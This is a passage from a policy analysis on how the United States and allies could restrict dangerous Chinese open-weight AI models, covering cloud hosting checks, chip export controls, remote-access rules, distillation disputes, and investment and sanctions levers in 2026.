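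Cloud providers could also check their customers. This matters most for bare servers, where the customer installs the software and the provider may not know which model is running. A provider could search for files identical to K3's, but a compressed or fine-tuned copy would not match, and lawful customers would resent the search. A more practical check is to verify the identity of anyone who reserves enough accelerators to run a model of K3's size. Many of these customers will have nothing to do with K3, so the check would mainly help investigators after an attack.

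The November rule already requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The rule mainly concerns training, but the same records could help trace someone who runs a dangerous model.

Liability rules would let hosts decide whether to offer a model. An order that the White House considered in 2025 would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and paid for any breach. No host can honestly guarantee that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters has no hidden flaw, so the order would have worked much like a ban. Amazon might survive a large claim, but a smaller host might not, and hosting could end up in the hands of a few giant companies. A better rule would make hosts liable only if they skipped specified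 tests or ignored clear signs of misuse.

### What Washington considered and what it did

The liability order was one of several plans in 2025. Axios reports that the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning about Chinese laboratories. The Commerce Department considered putting the laboratories on the Entity List and circulated draft rules against Chinese open models under its supply-chain powers. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all these plans.

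K3 revived the idea of a ban in July 2026. By then Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser whom Axios names among the key voices in the earlier debate, had left, and officials more worried about national security had gained influence. On 22 July the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies sent a letter opposing a ban. It cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders used open-weight models in their products. The letter warned that foreign competitors would keep the access that American startups lost, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank that also opposes a ban. By August the opponents of a ban seemed to be winning, according to an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA).

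In November the administration was considering a milder measure. Three people told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage such use without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support.

The Republican chairs of two House committees have also put pressure on companies, sending letters to Airbnb, Anysphere and the delivery company DoorDash about their use of Chinese models. But in September Reuters found that the federal government was itself using a Chinese model, made by Alibaba, to help people search proposed regulations on one of its websites.

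By the start of December 2026, the federal government had restricted its own and Pentagon contractors' use of DeepSeek, but it had not stopped private American companies from hosting or using Kimi. The defence act also bars intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, according to Tech Policy Press's *The good, bad and really weird AI provisions*.

### What cloud providers say about testing

Cloud providers say little about whether they test the Chinese models they sell. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a specific one, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves the evaluation to the customer. Amazon and Google may have tested Chinese models privately, but their customers cannot rely on results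 they have not seen.

Amazon points to its filters instead. AWS's *DeepSeek-V3.1 model now available in Amazon Bedrock* mentions Bedrock's "robust guardrails", and IT168 reports that these also work with Kimi, filtering harmful content and blocking attempts to manipulate the model. Such filters are worth having, since CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

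A host can therefore restore some of the control that a developer gives up by publishing weights, because it can screen requests, keep records and ban abusers. But Amazon also rents out bare servers on which customers can run K3 themselves and decide whether to install any filter. A rule that covered only Bedrock would still let anyone who could afford to rent a server run K3 without one.

The Just Security article proposes that NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, write tests for hidden flaws and resistance to manipulation. NIST cannot make its standards binding, but large customers could demand them, and the government could later write them into its contracts. The article estimates that a robust testing programme at CAISI would cost $60 million a year. This is a modest sum, and the results would be useful even if the government never restricted any models.

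### Businesses, criminals and foreign states

A ban would affect lawful businesses most. Airbnb says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers, so ordering those providers to drop the models would end Airbnb's use of them. Companies with their own servers would be harder to inspect, but most would still obey because an employee or auditor could report them. Losing these models could raise businesses' costs considerably. Tom's Hardware reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase cut its AI spending nearly in half with models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi. DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $0.87 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5.

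Suhail Doshi, a startup founder quoted by CEPA, predicted that a ban would instantly kill "hundreds of companies". This is probably much too pessimistic for a targeted restriction, which would leave older models available. But the government would have to say what happens to a restricted model that an American startup has improved or a European company hosts, two questions the Atlantic Council raises.

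The usual objection to restricting the models is that only criminals would still have them. MacCarthy draws a comparison with gun bans and also replies that driving dangerous models underground would make them much less attractive to ordinary users.

The cost of hardware supports MacCarthy's reply for amateurs. If accelerators rent for $5 an hour, ten of them, barely enough to hold a model of that size, would cost $1,200 a day, and the attacker would also have to set them up. That might deter a teenager with a stolen credit card, but a ransomware gang that hopes to earn millions would pay.

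The gang might not need its own machines. Lü reports that Alibaba's cloud service also offers K3, and hosts in other countries can do the same. Tom's Hardware notes that a VPN, which hides a user's location, is enough to reach DeepSeek's website despite an American block, although payment restrictions are harder to avoid. If the United States acted alone, it would mostly send these customers to hosts abroad.

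The objection is strongest where a ban would take the model away from defenders. An American security team would lose K3.1 Pro, while the gang attacking its employer could still use it through a foreign host. The US government could avoid much of this by letting hosts keep offering the model to customers whose identity they have checked, with screening for attacks and an exception for security teams. Criminals would lose anonymous access to American hosts, and lawful users would lose much less. Companies running the model on their own servers could register with the government instead, though the government would have to trust them to do so.

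Pressure on hosts would have almost no effect on foreign states with capable intelligence services. China has its own data centres and hosts. Russia might find it harder to rent American chips openly, but it could rent them through a front company or buy its own. Running a model like K3 takes about a dozen accelerators, which would fit in a van, while training one takes thousands, which are difficult to smuggle unnoticed.

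## Pressure on training: chips, rented computing power and distillation

If a coalition waits until Moonshot has finished a model, it can only try to limit the spread of copies. It could act earlier by restricting what the company needs for training. Developers mainly need computing power, which they can get by buying chips or renting capacity from a data centre in another country. Some also train on the outputs of stronger closed models, which reduces the computing power they need.

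### Chips and the machines that make them

US rules bar Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China. The Commerce Department decides case by case whether to license sales of the H200, which is one generation older. It granted some licences in May 2026, but few sales followed. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that H200 sales in China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 under these licences, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter.

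The administration can loosen these rules whenever it likes, so Congress wants to write the strictest of them into law. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which the House could vote on within days. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill would ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months. The ban began as the AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January, according to Lawfare. The act would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the ban has a good chance of becoming law.

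If Chinese companies cannot buy enough good chips, they can try to make them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls, cites an analysis of company plans, according to which the chips that China's Huawei produces in 2026 will have 4% of the total processing power of those Nvidia produces, falling to 2% in 2027. Chinese factories lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and cannot yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

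The United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan since 2022 to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, as American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes. China can still buy some older machines. The MATCH Act, another part of the defence bill, would give allied governments 150 days to adopt controls like Washington's. If they refused, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' equipment, according to Roll Call. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, the leading maker of lithography machines, which expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China.

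Negotiators softened the act's rules on servicing, so ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China but would not be banned outright from doing so. These rules could affect machines that Chinese factories already own, whereas a sales ban affects only new ones.

Estimates of China's share of the world's computing power are rough. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in early 2025 China hosted about 15% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, against 75% for the United States. Epoch counted machines by location, so it would have missed the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to a study that Anthropic cites, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls, which would give China about 8% of the two countries' total. That projection isn't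 directly comparable with Epoch's count, and Anthropic, which sells models that compete with China's, wants the tighter controls.

Smuggling makes the true figure harder to estimate. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If a server with eight accelerators costs $400,000, those servers would contain about 50,000 accelerators. Anthropic also cites government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December that smugglers were getting computers with the company's chips into China. Feith (2026) testified to the Senate Banking Committee that smuggling and loopholes suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China.

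The Chip Security Act, the third chip measure in the defence bill, is meant to catch such diversions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March, according to American Compass, a think tank that supports the act. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a way of verifying that exported chips have not been diverted. The department could choose among several methods, including signals that reveal a chip's location and periodic inspections.

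*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that smugglers can prepare for inspections that come at predictable times. Rehman has no legal background, but the point is sound, and Commerce could fix the problem by making inspections random. Location signals would be harder to fool. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could track its chips. Nvidia has not confirmed this, though it now plans to require some foreign cloud customers to install tracking software. Neither inspections nor tracking would recover the chips already in China.

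### Renting chips in other countries

Export rules have mostly controlled where a chip goes. If Nvidia lawfully ships a server to Jakarta, a company in Shanghai can send its data there over the internet, train a model and download the weights without the server's chips ever entering China.

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives several examples of Chinese companies using advanced chips abroad. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

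Tan doubts that a deal the size of INF Tech's matters much, because training a new frontier model would take far more chips. That is probably right about the largest American models, but a dangerous open-weight model may need much less. A rough calculation shows the difference:

training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

K3 would have taken about 10^25 FLOP to train if Moonshot used 16 trillion tokens. If each Blackwell chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, a run of that size would take 2,300 chips about 50 days, or 15,000 chips about eight days. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 2,300 chips almost 14 years. These figures leave out experiments and failed runs, which can use more computing power than the final run. Even so, a rule that covered only the very largest customers could miss a developer capable of training a model like K3.

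The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on rented chips in November. The rule followed suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, had sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips (McQue, 2026). BIS (2026) says it wants to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on shipping chips.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying American-owned customers. The law firm says the rule took effect on 19 November, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms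 rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay, so some data centres may have until February to comply.

The rule leaves a gap inside the United States. When Nvidia sells chips to an American cloud company for use in Virginia, the chips aren't exported, so BIS has little power over who rents them. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by treating remote use of a chip as an export. The House passed the 2024 version, which stalled in the Senate, and had passed a revised version by May.

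The defence bill would also order the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access, but Faisal describes that provision as covering overseas data centres. The bill might therefore do little about American ones. A weaker proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A provider that earns a lot from a suspicious customer would have little reason to report that customer.

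Cloud companies object that they would have to investigate their customers. A Chinese developer could rent through a shell company, hide its location, or divide a training run among several data centres so that none receives a large order. Cloud companies would pay for most of the checks, and Tan warns that some might switch to Chinese chips to avoid them. This is not an immediate danger, because Chinese manufacturers have few chips to spare for export.

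Host countries would lose business and would have to accept American rules for data centres on their soil. Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years, so a sudden cut-off could leave a data centre without its main tenant. Tan suggests applying the strictest checks to known Entity List companies and to customers who rent more than a set amount. This would spare most ordinary businesses, though based on the calculation above, the amount would probably have to be fairly low.

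Tan also objects that Washington gives up leverage by acting too early. While Chinese companies can rent American chips, the United States can threaten to stop them, and its intelligence agencies may learn something from what the companies do. The November rule has carried out much of that threat. It has also made licences more valuable, since a Chinese company that cannot rent a Blackwell has more reason to bargain for permission to use one.

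### Training on a stronger model's answers

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions and collects the answers, usually discarding those that are wrong or poorly written. The developer then trains its own model to produce similar answers. With access to the stronger model's weights, it can also train its model to match the probabilities the stronger model assigns to each possible next word. These carry more information than the text alone, which is normally all that users of a closed model see.

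When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, the model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition. It scored 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, without R1's answers. No one disputes that DeepSeek may distill its own model in this way.

Distillation mainly replaces this later stage of training, in which a model learns to reason, follow instructions and use tools. It can also save a company the cost of hiring experts to write examples. It does not replace the first and usually larger stage, in which the model learns from trillions of words of text. The Qwen model had already completed that stage when DeepSeek began.

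The scale of the alleged copying is consistent with this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, 3.4 million of them by Moonshot. If each exchange averaged 3,000 tokens, which is a guess, Moonshot would have collected about 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 16 trillion in the example above. Those tokens could still be valuable, because a developer can choose questions in the areas where its own model is weak.

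According to a CEPA article, after K3's launch Washington accused Moonshot of building a "sophisticated internal platform" on American intellectual property. The article argues that K3 also shows that Chinese researchers are very good, whatever part distillation played.

Judging by the dates, K3 probably gained little from distilling the newest American models. Mythos 5 came out only in June, and Khawam reports that Anthropic disabled it and Fable 5 worldwide after the Commerce Department's order of 12 June. Moonshot announced K3 about five weeks after that order. A few weeks might be enough to collect answers for the last stage of training, but not to build a model of K3's size. But Moonshot could have used older closed models for much longer, so the dates do not rule out distillation in general.

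The White House responded to the companies' complaints on 23 April. In a memo, its science office promised to help American developers share information and detect unauthorised copying, and to work with them on holding offenders to account, according to Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). A draft House bill, reported a week earlier, would have the government name Chinese and Russian companies that copy American models and consider sanctions against them (Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms*, 2026). By mid-May the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved legislation on distillation.

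The law does not clearly treat distillation as theft. Anthropic asks Congress to clarify that what it calls distillation attacks are illegal. The July industry letter asks policymakers not to confuse distillation with "unlawful misappropriation", because developers everywhere use the technique. A workable rule would probably have to prohibit fraud, such as using fake accounts or evading regional bans, but let companies distil models they have permission to use.

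Closed developers can verify customers, watch for unusual patterns of use, and reveal less of how a model reached its answer. They can also warn each other about suspicious accounts, which helps when a banned customer moves to a rival. These measures make copying harder but probably won't stop it, since a patient developer can spread its questions across many ordinary-looking accounts. Stricter checks also inconvenience honest customers. And no check applies to open-weight models, so Moonshot could legally learn from Amazon's Ergo wherever Ergo is stronger than Moonshot's own model.

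### Whether less computing power means a longer lag

The case for controls assumes that a developer with less computing power falls further behind. A simple model, with invented numbers, gives an idea of how far. A developer's "effective compute" is its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its training methods. If effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of g each year, and controls leave an outside developer with 1/k of the computing power it would otherwise have had, then:

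extra lag in months = 12 × log k ÷ log g

| Computing power the outsider loses | Extra lag if the frontier grows 4-fold a year | Extra lag if it grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half (k = 2) | 6 months | 3.6 months |
| Three quarters (k = 4) | 12 months | 7.2 months |
| Nine tenths (k = 10) | 20 months | 12 months |

Large cuts in computing power cause fairly modest delays, especially when the frontier is moving fast. With ten-fold annual growth, a developer five months behind would have to lose about three quarters of its computing power to fall 12 months behind, the low end of the 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for. The cuts would also take time to work. If a company owns 100,000 chips and planned to buy another 100,000 over the next year, a complete ban on new purchases would not reduce it to half its planned total until the end of that year.

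Efficiency gains could cancel the effect. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories are adapting to the shortage instead of being held back by it, and gives DeepSeek as an example. DeepSeek reported training V3, the base model for R1, in about two months on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules. If an outsider doubles the efficiency of its methods and no one else does, it can lose half its chips without falling further behind.

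Anthropic replies that efficiency gains also depend on computing power, because researchers need it to test new ideas. Such gains may also fail to shorten the lag because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of their methods, which American laboratories can apply to far more chips. When both sides become twice as efficient, the gap between them stays the same. The exchange of methods favours American laboratories because they keep more of their own discoveries secret.

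But for a danger that starts at a fixed level of capability, the gap matters less than the total computing power needed to reach that level. Suppose a model that can help someone make a virus takes 8,000 chips to train today, and training methods become twice as efficient every year. In three years it would take only 1,000. Chip controls would have to become stricter each year to keep that model out of reach, and eventually the number of chips would be too small to control.

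So far there is little evidence that the controls work. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models' lag in hacking skills shrank while Chinese companies could not legally buy the best American chips. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* concludes that export controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. This period was not a fair test of strict controls, however, because Chinese companies could smuggle chips, rent them abroad and distil American models. The November rule will be a better test, though developers may take many months to release models trained entirely under it.

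The best evidence that the shortage matters comes from Chinese companies. Anthropic quotes an executive at one Chinese cloud company who called the impact of American chip supplies "huge, really huge". Executives may exaggerate a shortage to win government support, but Beijing would prefer them to call the controls useless, as its officials and state media do. Less computing power probably lengthens the lag, by months in most cases. Lengthening it by years would require much deeper cuts than the United States has achieved.

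### What denial could encourage

Critics of chip controls fear that the controls speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on developing better chips. CEPA's article predicts that the controls will give American companies only a handful of years before China has advanced factories of its own.

Selling chips to China has not stopped Beijing's push for self-sufficiency, which weakens this argument. Tan reports that Beijing increasingly requires technology companies to use Chinese chips, and Lawfare describes Beijing as both approving and throttling imports of American chips. China also began investing heavily in chipmaking years before the American controls. Denying chips to China probably adds some demand for Huawei's products, but Huawei already has more customers than it can supply, so it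 needs better factories more than it needs buyers. To make chip controls last, the coalition therefore has to control chipmaking equipment as well.

China can also retaliate. When Washington extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American weapons makers need for magnets. Both governments backed down under a one-year truce. Coalition members would have to expect similar retaliation for tighter chip controls.

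A company short of chips, as Moonshot was after K3's launch, has more reason to publish its model's weights, because hosts abroad can then serve the model on their own chips. Chip controls could delay Moonshot's next model by a few months but also make the company more likely to release it openly. This incentive is not decisive, since Anthropic observes that some Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models closed despite the shortage.

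A coalition could weaken that incentive by letting Chinese developers rent chips for inference but not for training. The same chips can often do both, so data centre operators would have to check what their customers were running.

Pressure on training also affects models that nobody plans to publish. A shortage of Blackwell chips slows a closed commercial model, a secret military one and a harmless translation program as much as it slows the next Kimi. Limits on distillation also affect closed models, because a company can distil an American model without publishing the result. If chips became very scarce, Beijing could direct them to its military projects first. This might leave fewer for open-weight models, as the coalition wants, but it would not slow the military models that led Washington to restrict chips.

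The coalition could instead offer a developer chips on condition that it submits its models for testing and does not publish any that fail. That would target open release, but Washington would have to supply computing power that the developer could also use to train a secret model.

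## Pressure through investors, stock markets and sanctions

A developer has to pay for chips, researchers and failed experiments long before a model earns anything. Several Chinese companies that publish weights have raised part of that money abroad, and some earn dollars from foreign customers. Allied governments could threaten that funding or revenue, and offer to leave both alone if a developer keeps a dangerous model closed.

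A company that runs short of money may delay its next model or make it smaller. A company with plenty of money might also hold back one set of weights if its owners were threatened with losing their foreign shareholders.

A developer that loses some investors can often still raise the money it needs, but on worse terms. Suppose a developer wants to raise $2 billion. If investors value the company at $20 billion, including the new money, it has to sell them 10% of its shares. If fear of sanctions cuts the valuation to $16 billion, it has to sell 12.5%, but it still gets the $2 billion and can train the model.

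Excluding a company from a stock exchange or index puts even less direct pressure on it. Index funds buy the shares of every company in an index, so a company that drops out loses those buyers and its share price tends to fall. But trades between investors don't change the company's cash, so the lower price affects it only when it issues new shares or pays its staff in stock. The New York Stock Exchange delisted China Mobile in 2021 because of an American investment ban, and a year later the company raised more than $7 billion in Shanghai.

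Losing access to dollar payments would hurt much sooner. Banks around the world settle dollar payments through accounts at American banks, so even a bank with no American owners avoids customers whose assets Washington has frozen. Carrie Lam, then Hong Kong's chief executive, said in 2020 that she was keeping piles of cash at home because American sanctions had left her without a bank account. A freeze on Moonshot's assets would end its revenue-sharing deal with Amazon and make it hard to collect money from most other foreign customers.

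It might also make Moonshot more willing to publish. If the company could no longer collect money from large hosts, it would lose little by dropping its licence terms for them and giving away its next model without conditions.

### What each American list does

The Entity List restricts exports but does not freeze assets, and Americans may still buy a listed company's shares and use its products. Zhipu (Z.ai), the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, has been on the list since January 2025. Even so, the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models, according to Just Security.

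When Treasury puts a company on its list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), Americans must freeze any of the company's property they hold and stop almost all dealings with the company.

| List or rule | What it restricts | Freezes assets? | Chinese AI companies affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List (Commerce) | Exports to the company | No | Zhipu, SenseTime, iFlytek |
| SDN list (Treasury) | Almost all dealings with Americans | Yes | None of the leading open-weight developers |
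| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex list (Treasury) | Americans' trading in the company's shares | No | SenseTime |
| Outbound investment rules (Treasury) | New American stakes in private developers | No | Any developer above a compute threshold |
| Chinese military companies list (Pentagon) | Pentagon contracts | No | Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent |

The outbound investment rules, in force since January 2025, set criteria instead of naming companies. They forbid Americans to buy a stake in a Chinese company that develops a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological. For models below those limits but above 10^23 FLOP, the investor has to notify Treasury. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the general compute limit, an American fund could therefore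 have bought new Moonshot shares in 2025 as long as it notified Treasury. K3 may well exceed 10^25 FLOP, a threshold the EU also uses, so a careful fund would now avoid investing in Moonshot.

The investment restrictions have a large exception for publicly traded shares. An American fund that cannot invest in Moonshot can still buy shares in Zhipu or its rival MiniMax on the Hong Kong exchange. A developer can regain access to ordinary American investors by going public, unless Treasury puts it on the military-industrial list.

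These rules were first based on a 2023 presidential order, and Congress gave them a statutory basis in December 2025 with the COINS Act, part of the annual defence bill. Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* explains that Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue new regulations and that the old ones apply until then. The act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the covered technologies and exempts transactions below a minimum size, according to Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025). The existing rules already treat Hong Kong and Macau as part of China, as Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) notes, so a developer cannot avoid them by moving its head office to Hong Kong.

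Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) expects the act's exceptions to give investors in capital markets more certainty. That certainty would be good for pension funds, but the paper's expectation suggests that the new regulations will keep the exception for traded shares.

The Pentagon's list includes the most famous companies but has one of the narrowest legal effects. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) reports that the June 2026 update added 65 companies and subsidiaries and removed 10. The additions included Alibaba and Baidu. Since 30 June, the Pentagon has generally been barred from signing contracts with listed companies, but the immediate impact is likely to be limited because of the kind of companies involved, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major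 Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). Listed companies can still do business in the United States, and Alibaba still trades in New York, as The Wire China (2026) points out.

Investors take the Pentagon's list of firms aiding China's military seriously anyway. In February the Pentagon posted a version naming Alibaba and Baidu, and although it withdrew that version within minutes, the posting unsettled both companies' shares, according to Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China’s Military* (2026).

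### What happened to Zhipu and other blacklisted companies

Blacklisting Zhipu had no obvious effect on its ability to raise money. The US Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List because it believed Zhipu's research was helping to modernise China's military. Within about three months, state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu had put about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) into the company. In January 2026 it sold shares in Hong Kong for about $560 million.

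Zhipu also became more open. Customers could use its best model of 2024, GLM-4-Plus, only through an API. In July 2025 the company published the weights of its new flagship, GLM-4.5, and a year later its GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model at hacking until K3 came out. Being on the Entity List did not stop Zhipu from publishing weights, though it probably did not cause the change either. DeepSeek released R1 in the same month as the blacklisting, and R1's success gave every Chinese developer a reason to copy DeepSeek's openness.

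The list may have kept Zhipu from getting some chips. In early 2026 it rationed new subscriptions to its coding service because it lacked computing power. But Moonshot, which was not on the list, had the same problem after K3's launch, so the general limits on chip exports to China probably mattered more.

SenseTime, a facial-recognition company, is a better test of an investment ban. Treasury put it on the military-industrial list in December 2021, just before its planned share sale in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American buyers and raised about $740 million before the end of the month. State-backed funds and other large investors had increased their commitments from $450 million to $512 million.

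Huawei suffered far more than SenseTime. Its revenue fell by 29% in 2021, after the US government stopped foreign factories from using American technology to make Huawei's chips, and had almost recovered by 2024. SenseTime replaced its American investors in less than three weeks, but Huawei could not quickly replace its chip suppliers.

Export blacklisting also costs American companies money. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that American companies that had supplied blacklisted Chinese customers lost a total of about $130 billion in market value. Cutting off Zhipu or Moonshot would cost much less, because American companies already cannot sell them the best chips.

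### Who pays for the leading Chinese models

A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy, "backed by state policy and capital". State money is important to Zhipu, but private Chinese companies pay for much of the rest.

DeepSeek long relied on its parent, the hedge fund High Flyer, for funding. In October 2026 it completed a $15 billion private funding round, nearly twice its original target, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). The reported investors include the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. The Pentagon had put both on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, but the listing evidently did not stop them from financing a leading AI developer.

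Moonshot's backers include Alibaba, Tencent and HongShan, formerly the Chinese arm of the American venture capital firm Sequoia. At the end of 2025, Moonshot raised about $500 million in a round led by IDG Capital. MiniMax went public in Hong Kong a day after Zhipu and raised about $620 million. Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund was among the buyers. Alibaba and Xiaomi can pay for their own models out of profits from shopping, cloud services and phones.

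The four fundraisings with known totals, DeepSeek's and Moonshot's rounds and the Hong Kong share sales by Zhipu and MiniMax, add up to about $16.7 billion. DeepSeek raised about nine times as much as the other three combined. Public sources do not give a full breakdown by nationality, so any estimate of what allied governments could block depends on guesswork. If investors in allied countries supplied half of the money for Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, which is probably a high estimate, and none of DeepSeek's, the allies could have blocked about $840 million, or 5% of the total. If they also supplied a tenth of DeepSeek's money, the share would be 14%.

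Indirect ownership gives a coalition little leverage over DeepSeek. Prosus, an investment company listed in Amsterdam, owns more than a fifth of Tencent, and Americans hold a great deal of Alibaba stock. But Tencent can finance DeepSeek from its own earnings, which would not fall if Prosus had to sell its shares to a buyer in Shanghai. Freezing Tencent's or Alibaba's assets would seriously damage both companies, but it would also leave American and European pension funds with shares they could not sell. That is a lot of harm to cause for influence over a startup in which Tencent or Alibaba has a stake.

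### Bessent's threat and what followed

On 21 July 2026, five days after Moonshot announced K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would examine Chinese open models for stolen intellectual property and could sanction their makers. *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent's evidence was the "watermarks" of American models that officials were finding in many Chinese ones. Such traces would be a reason to investigate but weak proof of theft, because the public web is full of text written by American models, and a developer can pick it up without querying Claude.

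The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 and of using restricted chips, both directly and through data centres in Thailand. The chip allegation would be the more natural basis for an Entity List case, since that list exists to enforce export policy.

Several laws could support a penalty for distillation. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends considering both the Entity List and the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which requires sanctions for significant theft of trade secrets. The Act doesn't fit distillation well. Anthropic sells Claude's answers to anyone with an account, so Moonshot could argue that they were never secret. That argument would be weaker if Moonshot had extracted reasoning that Anthropic hides.

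Congress has tried to write clearer rules. The House bill on distillation, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, cleared the Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Companies could stay on the bill's public list of attackers for up to five years. Officials would have 210 days to vote on adding those companies and their majority-owned affiliates to the Entity List (LegisLetter's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*). A Senate bill from August, the *BLADE Act* (2026), distinguishes "model extraction attacks" from training that respects the terms of service, which it treats as legitimate research.

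Zhou reports that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee was still recommending that the government penalize "illicit extraction". The government appears not to have sanctioned Moonshot, DeepSeek or MiniMax by early December.

The State Department did use the trade-secrets law in another AI case. On 19 October it sanctioned Zhisuan, a Shanghai startup whose founder, Linwei Ding, had taken more than 2,000 pages of confidential files from Google. It also sanctioned MiraclePlus, an incubator that had given Zhisuan seed money, and three related funds. The measures stop Americans from buying significant amounts of the companies' shares or debt but do not freeze assets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google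 Trade Secrets* (2026).

Other investors will notice MiraclePlus's involvement in the case. A fund that hopes to raise dollars for its next ten startups may avoid a startup that could get it sanctioned. But the case involved a criminal conviction and copied files, and an investor in Moonshot would not face anything that clear.

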